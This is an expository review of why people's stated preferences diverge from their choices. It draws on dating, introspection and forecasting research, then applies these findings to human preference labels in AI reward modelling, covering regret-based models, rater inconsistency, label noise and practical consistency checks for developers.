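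Some indirect evidence suggests that choices on a dating site are relevant to marriage. In *Matching and sorting in online dating*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) used their estimates of users' preferences to predict who would pair up with whom. They applied the Gale-Shapley algorithm, in which one side makes offers and the other keeps the best offer so far, until no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The predicted couples resembled the site's actual matches. The partners were also similar to each other, as real spouses are, though sometimes less so. This supports the estimates as a description of how a population pairs up, but it doesn't show whether the couples would be happy.

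Profiles also leave out much of what people later value. In the 43-country study, loyalty and supportiveness were among the three traits that best predicted how people evaluated a partner, and neither is easy to see in a photo or a bio. Witmer and colleagues report that sexual fidelity had a relatively large effect on people's choices when Mogilski and colleagues included it in written descriptions of potential partners. Looks may therefore dominate in app experiments in large part because an app can show them more easily than traits like loyalty.

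## Why statements and experience come apart

Suppose a man says that ambition matters a great deal to him, but he likes his ambitious dates no better than the others. This mismatch has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. He may not know what attracts him. He may have wrongly imagined what life with an ambitious partner would be like, or made up an answer to complete a questionnaire. Or his answer may be right, and the study too noisy to confirm it.

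### Not knowing the causes of one's own judgements

Eastwick and Finkel discussed their speed-dating results in light of Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) argument, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this account, when asked why they liked something, people name a plausible cause, and they are right only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

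In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

If people's explanations come from general theories about what affects people, outsiders should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the extract without the description predicted almost the same effect.

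*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later suspicions were counted. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found explanations for the swapped photographs as confident and detailed as explanations of real choices.

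This effect, called choice blindness, also occurs with text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses, and later showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials. According to Wu, people in earlier studies noticed between a third and a half of the changes when the choices concerned their own moral attitudes. Some people who don't object may still notice the swap, since nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

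These experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence of why someone chose as they did. They don't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since a participant may have picked the face she preferred and then failed to notice the swap.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do have some insight into how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the reported weights correlated at 0.80 with the weights inferred from a person's choices, and at 0.86 in a second study. The correlation was 0.57 when people chose between films. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report,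 but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned more money for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So participants seem to have known something about their choices that they couldn't have worked out from general theories or from watching themselves choose.

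The two sets of results are compatible because the situations differed. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute, so people only had to say how much each one had counted. Nisbett and Wilson write that they deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and few shoppers would think to list an item's position on a table as a reason for choosing it. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book in which Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate.

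The timing of the question matters too. The home-hunters described choices they had just made, after being told to pay attention to how they chose. People surveyed about their ideal partner have to say how much each quality matters before they choose, and nobody knows whether the home-hunters could have done that accurately.

If limited access causes the gap between statements and choices, the gap should be widest for influences people don't think of. In the 43-country study, people did underrate how much it matters that a partner smells good, although being in love may also make people like how their partner smells.

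### Giving reasons can change the preference

People who can't identify their real reasons may come to believe the ones they give. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two studies of what happens when people analyse their reasons. In the first, 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam, and those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than the other students. In the second, 243 students chose between college courses, and analysing reasons again lowered their agreement with expert opinion. But Wilson later acknowledged that a person who disagrees with the experts may still be happy with their choice.

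Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured how satisfied people were after making a choice, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies. All the students rated the posters and then, with nobody watching, chose one to take home.

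Of the students who hadn't given reasons, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale combining these answers, students who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26. A rating taken on the day of the choice would not have shown this difference, because students who had given reasons then liked their chosen poster at least as much as the others liked theirs.

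The proposed explanation is that people mention what is easy to put into words. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), although students who gave no reasons clearly preferred the art. The attitudes implied by a student's reasons correlated at 0.93 with the ratings she gave a few minutes later. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons then faded and the students' usual tastes returned, leaving some with a humorous poster they no longer preferred.

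On this account, students who gave reasons but still chose an art poster should have been as happy as those who chose art without giving reasons, but they averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23. These subgroups are small, and the students sorted themselves into them, so the difference may be due to chance. The main result is also imprecise. Among the 40 people reached by phone, satisfaction differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but the data are compatible with anything from a very small effect to a very large one.

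The closest repetition provides only limited support for this finding. In *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006), Dijksterhuis and van Olden also gave people posters, and those who deliberated before choosing were less satisfied weeks later than those who did a distracting puzzle first. However, a large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no general advantage for deciding after distraction.

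The harm probably depends on the person and the product. It appeared mostly among students who had taken few art courses, although the difference between them and the other students was not statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues expect little harm with something like a can opener, because the reasons people can give for liking one are mostly the real ones. They also report that people who focus on how they feel, without explaining why, don't change their attitudes in this way.

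### Misjudging how an outcome will feel

People may know what attracts them now and still be wrong about what they will enjoy later. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. Research by Daniel Gilbert and by Timothy Wilson, who also ran the jam and poster studies, suggests that people often expect an event to affect them more strongly and for longer than it does. They overlook what else will be going on in their lives and underestimate how quickly they will get used to the change.

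A university housing lottery provided a good test because it assigned students to houses by chance. In *Location, Location, Location* (2003), Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert asked students how happy they would be in each house they might be assigned. The students expected the house to make a large difference, but after living there, those in desirable and undesirable houses reported being about equally happy. The students had based their forecasts on location and other physical features, which varied a lot between houses. Their actual happiness depended more on their social life, which varied less.

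People easily make this mistake when they compare options. They focus on the features that differ, even if those matter little later, and overlook an important feature that all the options share. Someone comparing dating profiles, for example, may concentrate on height and jobs.

People show a similar bias when they predict how a breakup will feel. Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting Distress Following Romantic Breakup*, followed students who later broke up with their partners. The students were less upset than they had predicted shortly before the breakup, and those most in love had overestimated their distress the most.

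Part of this bias may come from how researchers ask. Levine and colleagues (2012) argue that people forecast how they will feel about an event but later report how they feel in general, so the two answers aren't directly comparable. Even an exaggerated forecast can still lead to the right choice. Someone who expects to rate two flats 9 and 3, but would actually rate them 7 and 6, will still pick the right one.

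People's forecasts also depend on their state when they make them. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for a set time the following week, when they could expect to be hungry or full.

| | Chose an unhealthy snack if hungry when asked | If full when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Will be hungry next week | 78% | 56% |
| Will be full next week | 42% | 26% |

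The workers took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also influenced them, even though it would be gone by then. People who calmly fill in a list of partner traits may underrate sexual attraction for the same reason. But we can't tell from the difference between the two states which one leads to better answers. A hungry person may choose what they want at that moment and later regret it.

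### General questions and particular people

People answer survey questions about ambition in general, but on a date they meet one ambitious person. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, people think about the abstract features of distant or hypothetical things and the concrete details of things close to them. If so, stated preferences should predict people's reactions to a description better than their reactions to meeting someone.

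In two laboratory experiments reported in *When and Why Do Ideal Partner Preferences Affect … Romantic Relationships?*, Eastwick, Finkel and Eagly (2011) had participants read a profile of a potential partner whose traits either matched or contradicted the participant's ideals. Participants preferred partners who matched their ideals when they had only read the profile, but matching no longer made a difference once they had met the person. Similarly, in the website experiment by da Silva Frost and colleagues, stated preferences lost their advantage once people had seen sample photographs.

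These results are clearer evidence for a difference between reading a description of someone and meeting them than for the theory. Eastwick and colleagues suggest that participants reinterpreted the traits after meeting the person, so that "assertive" meant something different in someone warm. Participants could have done this without thinking any more or less abstractly.

Making the question more specific may not be enough either. In Eastwick and Finkel's study, asking students what would matter to them on a four-minute date worked no better than asking about their ideals, and both questions were about someone they hadn't met.

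### Answers made up when someone asks

People may also have no existing preference to report. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that they often form one when asked, and that the method of asking affects the result. His main evidence came from gambling experiments. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but demand more money to sell the second bet than to sell the first. They focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

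An irrelevant number can influence how much people say they would pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest about $16. But almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, so their ranking of the two products was sensible even though the amounts were arbitrary. The usual name for this pattern is "coherent arbitrariness" (Schilbach, 2020, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*).

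Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) later found much weaker effects of this kind in experiments with ordinary products, so the keyboard effect may be unusually large.

A mistaken choice can also influence later ones. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who got the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action often rejected that outcome with great confidence. They also found that this rejection changed people's later preferences.

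The Northwestern speed-daters' stated partner ideals stayed fairly stable over a month, but they should have changed if people made them up from nothing for each survey. Making up preferences on the spot is a more likely explanation for answers about unfamiliar products, prices and choices between similarly appealing options than for answers about traits people have thought about for years.

### How much of the gap is measurement error?

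A sceptic could accept all of these experiments and still doubt that they explain the weak results in studies of partner preferences. Unreliable answers alone will weaken a correlation:

Observed correlation = True correlation × √(Reliability of statements × Reliability of revealed weights).

Reliability is 1 for a perfectly consistent measure and 0 for pure noise. For students' statements about looks in the Northwestern study, we can use 0.68, the correlation between their ratings a month apart. For the revealed weights, a rough range is 0.24 to 0.62, which is how well students' slopes for desire agreed with their slopes for saying yes and for chemistry. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is then between 0.40 and 0.65, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.20 to 0.32.

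The observed correlation was 0.03, and correcting for unreliability raises it only to between 0.05 and 0.07. But the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.18, which corresponds to a true correlation between 0.28 and 0.45. Even after correction, the result isn't evidence that people know what they want, although the study was too noisy and too small to rule out a moderate link.

Researchers may also measure an attribute differently from how people perceive it. A woman who wants an intelligent partner may be thinking of quick, interesting conversation, which an IQ score measures poorly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) distinguish this mismatch from limited self-insight in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. If the mismatch is responsible, statements and ratings should agree more as the measures get closer to what people perceive. This happened to some extent in their data on AI responses.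 When attraction depends on many traits at once, the link between any one trait and attraction will also be small.

However, measurement error cannot explain the results of the randomised experiments. In the poster study, noise would affect both groups of students equally, so it would not lead one group to choose art 95% of the time and the other 64%. Measurement error also does not easily explain the 43-country study, where people's own ideals added little to the prediction even though the sample was huge and people rated their ideal and actual partners on the same traits.

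Poor measurement can also make preferences look more useful than they are. The finding that a trait matters more to people who say they want it is an interaction effect, and Eastwick and Joel cite a large replication project in which only 22% of interaction effects replicated.

Measurement problems probably explain much of the weakness of single-trait results. The other causes have better support when choices are unfamiliar, influences are unlisted, or the feelings being predicted are far in the future. Each cause has a sign that researchers can look for before they change how they ask their questions.

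| Cause | Sign that reveals it | Change in how to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to causes | Something people never mention, such as position, changes their choices | Vary the options at random and infer the weights from choices |
| Reasoning that disturbs preference | People who give reasons choose differently and are less satisfied later | Record the choice before asking for reasons |
| Errors in forecasting feelings | The same person's forecast and later rating differ on the same question | Ask again after they have lived with the outcome |
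| A calm or aroused state | Answers change with hunger, desire or mood | Ask in both states |
| Abstract questions | Statements predict reactions to descriptions but not to encounters | Let people try real examples first |
| Preferences made up when asked | Answers change with the method or an irrelevant number | Ask in several ways and trust what stays the same |
| Measurement error | The link grows with repeated questions or measures closer to what people perceive | Repeat questions, combine traits and measure them as people perceive them |

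## What a preference label in AI training measures, and how to check it

A preference label is someone's answer to a question, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a statement about an ideal partner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes in detail how one team collected labels and used them to build a reward model. The 87 participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used facts about the participant, such as their job and recent events, and the other came from the same model without those facts.

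| Step | What the team did | What this assumes about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pairs | An AI evaluator picked 15 of 100 pairs per person, favouring those in which the personal facts changed the response most | The pairs differ in ways that matter to the rater |
| Showing them | Participants saw the question and both responses side by side | The rater reads both and is able to judge them |
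| Asking | Participants said which answer they would prefer to receive, from "A much better" to "B much better" | The rater has a preference and understands the question as others do |
| Timing | Participants answered at once | The rater would give the same answer on another day, or after using the response |
| Scoring | The team kept 291 clear preferences, recorded each as 1 or 0, and fitted one set of weights to them | All raters share one scale of quality and depart from it only at random |

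The choice of response pairs limits what the later steps can reveal. If both responses in every pair have the same tone, the labels can't show which tone people like, however many there are. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding out which preferences a dataset can measure.

Replacing the human rater with an AI judge also changes what the label measures. When the AI had ordinary instructions to use personal facts where relevant, participants preferred the personalised response in 39% of comparisons and the other response in 42%. AI judges chose the personalised response substantially more often than participants did. One judge matched participants' clear preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 73% for the research team's own reward model.

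### Judging what happened or judging the decision

Developers also have to assume what raters are judging. Much of the theory comes from tasks in which people compare short clips of behaviour, such as a simulated car driving. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with the lower regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the formulas are

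Partial return = Σr

Regret = V(start) − [Σr + V(end)],

where *r* is the reward at each step and V is the highest total reward still achievable from a given situation. Either partial return or negative regret then takes the place of utility in the logistic choice formula.

Their example is a car near a brick wall. Suppose a crash costs 10 points and a scrape costs 1.

| | Clip 1: the car speeds towards the wall and can no longer stop | Clip 2: the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape |
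|---|---|---|
| Best total available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best total available at the end | −10 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Raters who judge by partial return will, 73% of the time, prefer the car that is about to crash, because the crash happens after the clip ends, while those who judge by regret will almost always prefer the car that escapes. When Knox and colleagues collected people's labels for a simple grid world, regret predicted the labels better than partial return did.

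The two models also treat luck differently. The full version of regret depends on an action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket scores badly even if the ticket wins. Partial return counts the actual winnings, so the same purchase scores well. Someone rating an assistant that guessed correctly could reasonably use either standard.

The models make the same prediction when both clips start in the same situation and finish the task, with no luck involved. Two complete answers to a one-off question nearly meet these conditions. In a longer conversation the predictions can differ, because a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may lead to a better answer later.

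Suppose raters judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The fitted model will score clip 2 above clip 1, and the developer will wrongly conclude that scraping a wall earns more reward than driving without touching it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the fitted scores in this case approximate the "optimal advantage", which is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for every other action.

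The mistake often does little harm. If the scores are exactly right, the highest total an AI system can get by adding them up is zero, which it gets by taking the best action at every step. It therefore learns the right behaviour, usually faster than it would from the true rewards.

Even small errors in the learned scores can change what a system does. Labels depend only on differences between scores, so when the clips are the same length, adding 0.1 to the score of every step would fit the labels equally well. A system that adds up these scores could get a higher total by going round in circles than by finishing the task. Subtracting 0.1 from every step might instead make it finish too early. Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps.

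Chat models mostly avoid the problem because developers have usually trained them to maximise the score of each response separately. This is odd if the scores are rewards, since rewards should accumulate over a conversation, but it makes sense if they are advantages. A high score then means that a response is close to the best one possible at that point, even if it helps the user very little. Developers who add up scores over a whole conversation have to account for the difference between rewards and advantages.

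### What raters believe about the AI

A rater who judges clips by regret has to guess what the AI will do next. Suppose that in a third clip the car brakes early and stays safe but loses 3 points for the delay, so the clip's regret is 3. A rater who thinks the speeding car in clip 1 can't avoid the wall gives that clip a regret of 10 and prefers early braking. Another rater thinks the car is skilled enough to only scrape the wall, gives clip 1 a regret of 1, and prefers it. The two raters give opposite labels even though they weigh crashes and lost time the same way.

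A developer who ignores these beliefs will see only a disagreement about caution. The same could happen when raters compare an ambitious plan from an AI assistant with a modest one. People who remember weaker models may mark down a plan that the current model could carry out, and training on their labels would make the model propose plans that are too modest. Developers can check for this by asking raters what they expect the AI to do next and testing whether raters with different expectations choose differently.

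Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to text. They argue that people who judge unfinished reasoning imagine how it will end, and that their preference can reverse if they expect a bad ending instead of a good one. Their training method, RePO, defines the regret of a step as

Regret = V(before the step) − Q(after the step),

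where V is the best result available and Q is the result expected if the model that wrote the step carries on in its own way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for training a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. RePO extends DPO with a term for how far the model that wrote the response would later depart from the best behaviour.

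On AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare responses, a small model trained with RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 37%, compared with 24% for DPO and 35% for KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses. KTO beat RePO on another test, Arena-Hard (30% to 27%). These results suggest that RePO is a useful training method, but they are weak evidence about how people judge, because the preference data were synthetic, the labels for mathematics recorded only whether an answer was correct, and AI judges compared the responses.

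### Is there a preference behind the label?

Both models assume that raters have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether this is true before deciding how to combine labels. When two raters disagree, building a personalised model for each makes sense if they have different tastes, but not if one of them has no view and is picking at random.

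Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a range from non-attitudes, which contain no information about a person's values, to constructed preferences and then to genuine ones. They add a fourth category for faults in the measurement. The table shows scores that one person gave to the same AI response on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | Example | Main sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | The score changes over time, with no plausible reason | Exclude it or give it less weight |
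| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Equivalent wordings get different answers | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | The answer depends on presentation order, or an obvious failure gets a high score | Fix the task or screen the raters |
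| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85, which suggests a real but unsettled view | Answers mostly hold across time and wording, fit related answers and predict behaviour | Train on it |

The simplest check is temporal consistency, the share of repeated items on which a person gives the same answer. For a choice between two responses, random answers would match about 50% of the time. On a 100-point scale, researchers can count two scores as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. To measure framing consistency or order consistency, researchers change the wording or the order when they repeat an item, then calculate the same share.

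None of these diagnostics detects when raters interpret a term differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be consistent while answering a different question. To detect this, researchers have to compare how groups of raters respond to the same items, or interview raters about what the word means to them.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these pairs in which the prompt, response and AI model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

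The researchers selected only answers that had changed, so these figures don't show that most labels are non-attitudes. They also sorted the cases by hand, partly by content. Since they considered it implausible to have preferences about a greeting, they counted any large change in a greeting's score as a non-attitude almost by definition.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

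In PluriHarms, more consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 19% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings lean towards leniency, so the errors won't cancel out when ratings are averaged. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore favour people with extreme views over people with well-formed ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labels this way would produce a better reward model.

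### How often raters reverse themselves

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed all the attention checks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, each time with the patients and their details in a new order.

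| Source | Task | How often answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people repeated 75 choices between AI responses after three days | 32% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 people chose between patients up to ten times per pair | 6% to 20%, depending on the pair |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, PRISM | People scored near-identical AI responses | 20% differed by at least 15 points |
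| Ghafouri and colleagues, PluriHarms | People scored equivalent prompts for harm | 29% differed by more than 15 points |

The first two rows are closer than they look, because Keswani and colleagues counted how often people departed from their usual choice, which gives a lower figure than counting how often two of their answers differ. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, two of their answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. A rate of 6% corresponds to about 11%. The figure for AI responses is imprecise. With 75 choices, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 43%, and it would be wider if we accounted for the choices coming from only ten people.

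People change their answers most often when the choice is difficult. In the kidney study, they changed them least when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. When people compared responses, they chose the same one again 74% of the time if they had called it "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better".

Someone who reverses a choice may still have a preference. The logistic choice formula assumes that people choose inconsistently. A person who picks A over B 80% of the time will agree with their earlier choice 68% of the time, the same rate as for AI responses. But we would also see that rate if people had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and picked at random on the rest. Repeating each question more times helps to distinguish the two explanations. With four answers per pair, 15% of pairs would split two against two if people picked one option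 80% of the time on every pair, compared with 24% if they mixed firm preferences and random picks.

Some changes are systematic. In the kidney study, models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely more on the detail they considered most important. Their choices alone can't show whether they were getting tired or working out what they thought. A developer should trust the earlier answers if people were tired, but the later ones if they were learning. Lambert notes that unstable preferences are a problem for the common practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

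### Checks a developer can run

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a delay | Show the same pair days later and hide the first answer | Agreement is close to 50% |
| Change the wording | Ask an equivalent question in different words | Answers follow the wording |
| Reverse the order | Show the same two responses on opposite sides | The rater keeps choosing the same side |
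| Ask about related items | Include several items that involve the same value | A person's answers don't correlate |
| Compare interpretations | Ask raters what the criterion means | Groups apply different meanings consistently |
| Compare with a pooled model | Predict unseen labels with and without information about the individual | The individual model does no better |
| Swap profiles | Give a personalised model another rater's profile | Its accuracy doesn't fall |

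If agreement is around 70%, about 320 repeated pairs are enough to measure it to within 5 percentage points, though somewhat more are needed if a few people supply most of the repeats. Adding 320 repeats to a collection of 10,000 labels raises the cost by about 3%. The delay should be long enough for people to forget their first answers. Some repeats should keep the original order and wording, so that researchers can separate the effects of time, order and wording.

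AI judges' choices can also depend on the order of the options, so they need the same check. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges compared research ideas in both orders. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its choice at least 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80%. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its choice only 72% to 76% of the time. The two judges agreed exactly in 82% of cases, while human raters agreed in 44%. High agreement between AI judges may only reflect similar tendencies, so it can't replace comparing their choices with people's.

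The repeat check also shows how accurate a reward model can be. If a person repeats their choice 74% of the time and is equally unsure about every pair, they make their usual choice about 85% of the time. Even a perfect model of their preferences would then predict only about 85% of their labels. A model that matches more of its training labels than that is probably fitting noise.

Comparing models fitted to one person's answers with a pooled model fitted to everyone's tests whether people's choices contain individual information. The kidney study suggests that they do, because the individual models made fewer errors than the pooled model for both steady and unsteady raters. But the pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the individual models were smaller neural networks, so the difference in design may explain part of the gap. A fair comparison would use the same kind of model for both.

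Swapping raters' profiles is the same test as scoring a partner against a stranger's ideals. If a personalised reward model predicts 72% of raters' choices with their own profiles and 71% with other people's, almost all of its accuracy comes from preferences that people share. Developers should swap whole profiles, and only between people who asked similar questions. Otherwise, accuracy may fall only because the new profile no longer indicates what kind of question the rater was asking.

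### When imperfect labels are good enough

Many developers would reply that preference labels have already produced very useful models, whatever they measure. A simple calculation supports them. If a rater prefers A with probability *p*, and a share *τ* of answers flips at random, the labels will favour A with probability

τ + (1 − 2τ)p.

This is above 50% whenever *p* is, as long as *τ* is below 50%. For example, if *p* is 88% and *τ* is 15%, A still wins 77% of the time. The reward model will estimate the difference in utility as 1.2 instead of 2, but it will rank the responses correctly. To measure the weaker signal equally well, the developer needs about twice as many labels.

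Wu tested this by swapping labels before training reward models. Swapping 10% of them lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller of two models, and when 33% were wrong for the larger.

When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences, the signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people are least consistent when the differences are small. However, an unsure rater picks the worse response only some of the time, so ordinary hesitation should do less damage than reversing every label in the group.

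Developers may not notice when the labels have failed. Wu used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses. When half the training labels had been swapped, the selected responses were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the models' own scores for the selected responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a rising reward score is not evidence that responses are improving.

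Imperfect labels are easiest to justify when one response is clearly better, nearly everyone agrees that it is, and raters' mistakes are random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons used in RLHF meet these conditions. A developer who wants an assistant to write clearer summaries can probably rely on such labels without knowing whether they reflect deep values.

The case is weaker when raters share a bias, because more labels will only reinforce the same mistake in the reward model. It also fails for personalised assistants if the labels contain no stable individual preference. Decisions about harmful content are difficult too, because they often depend on whether a score is above or below a threshold. Random errors can leave a ranking intact and still move many prompts across that threshold.

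## Do stated priorities match the AI answers people reward?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, contains both what people said they wanted from an AI model before they saw any answers and how they later scored its answers. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries, who used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was to them that a model is factual, helpful, safe and so on. Then 1,396 of them held about six conversations each. Up to four models, from a set of 21, answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Participants sometimes gave very different scores to near-identical answers. After each conversation, they judged their favourite opening answer on the same attributes and said how much each had mattered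 to their choice.

PRISM can be used to compare people's stated priorities with their choices, but not with their later satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues found that participants' importance ratings correlated only weakly with what they later said about particular answers. They suggested that the conversations, the models or the task design might be responsible. Chen and colleagues examined this weak correlation more closely, using 29,347 opening answers.

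The raw importance ratings don't distinguish participants very well. The averages were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for good writing. Only reflecting the user's own values averaged near the middle of the scale, at 54. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities. They subtracted each person's average rating from that person's seven ratings, then divided by the standard deviation of those seven ratings. Someone who gives creativity an 80 and everything else a 95 then has a low priority for creativity, even though 80 is a high rating.

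### What raised people's ratings

Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the results. They measured twelve features of each answer and estimated how many points each feature added, controlling for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Points per standard deviation | Related survey item |
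|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | +1.58 | Good writing |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | Safety |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | None |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. The researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words, and the median answer had 57, so at that length an extra sentence may well have added something useful. The result doesn't show that people would prefer 900 words to 600. The researchers also didn't randomise length. The association was weaker (1.84 points) later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model.

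People might also have rewarded length as a sign of something the survey did cover, because participants saw longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. If so, those who put factuality first should have given length more weight, but they did not.

### Three ways to measure the same attribute

To test whether stated priorities predict what people reward, Chen and colleagues let the weight of each attribute vary with a person's priority for it:

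Weight of attribute = β + γ × Stated priority.

Like β3 in the level metric, γ is positive if people who prioritise an attribute reward it more. The researchers measured each attribute in three ways.

| Measure | How they built it | Average γ over seven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature of the text, chosen to match the survey item | 0.09 |
| Composite | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' judgements of the attribute | 0.42 |
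| Model profile | Other participants' average judgement of the model on that attribute | 0.93 |

The text proxy for factuality was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, and the proxy for safety was the number of phrases such as "seek professional help". Stated priorities did not predict how much people rewarded these proxies (95% confidence interval for the average γ: −0.08 to 0.25).

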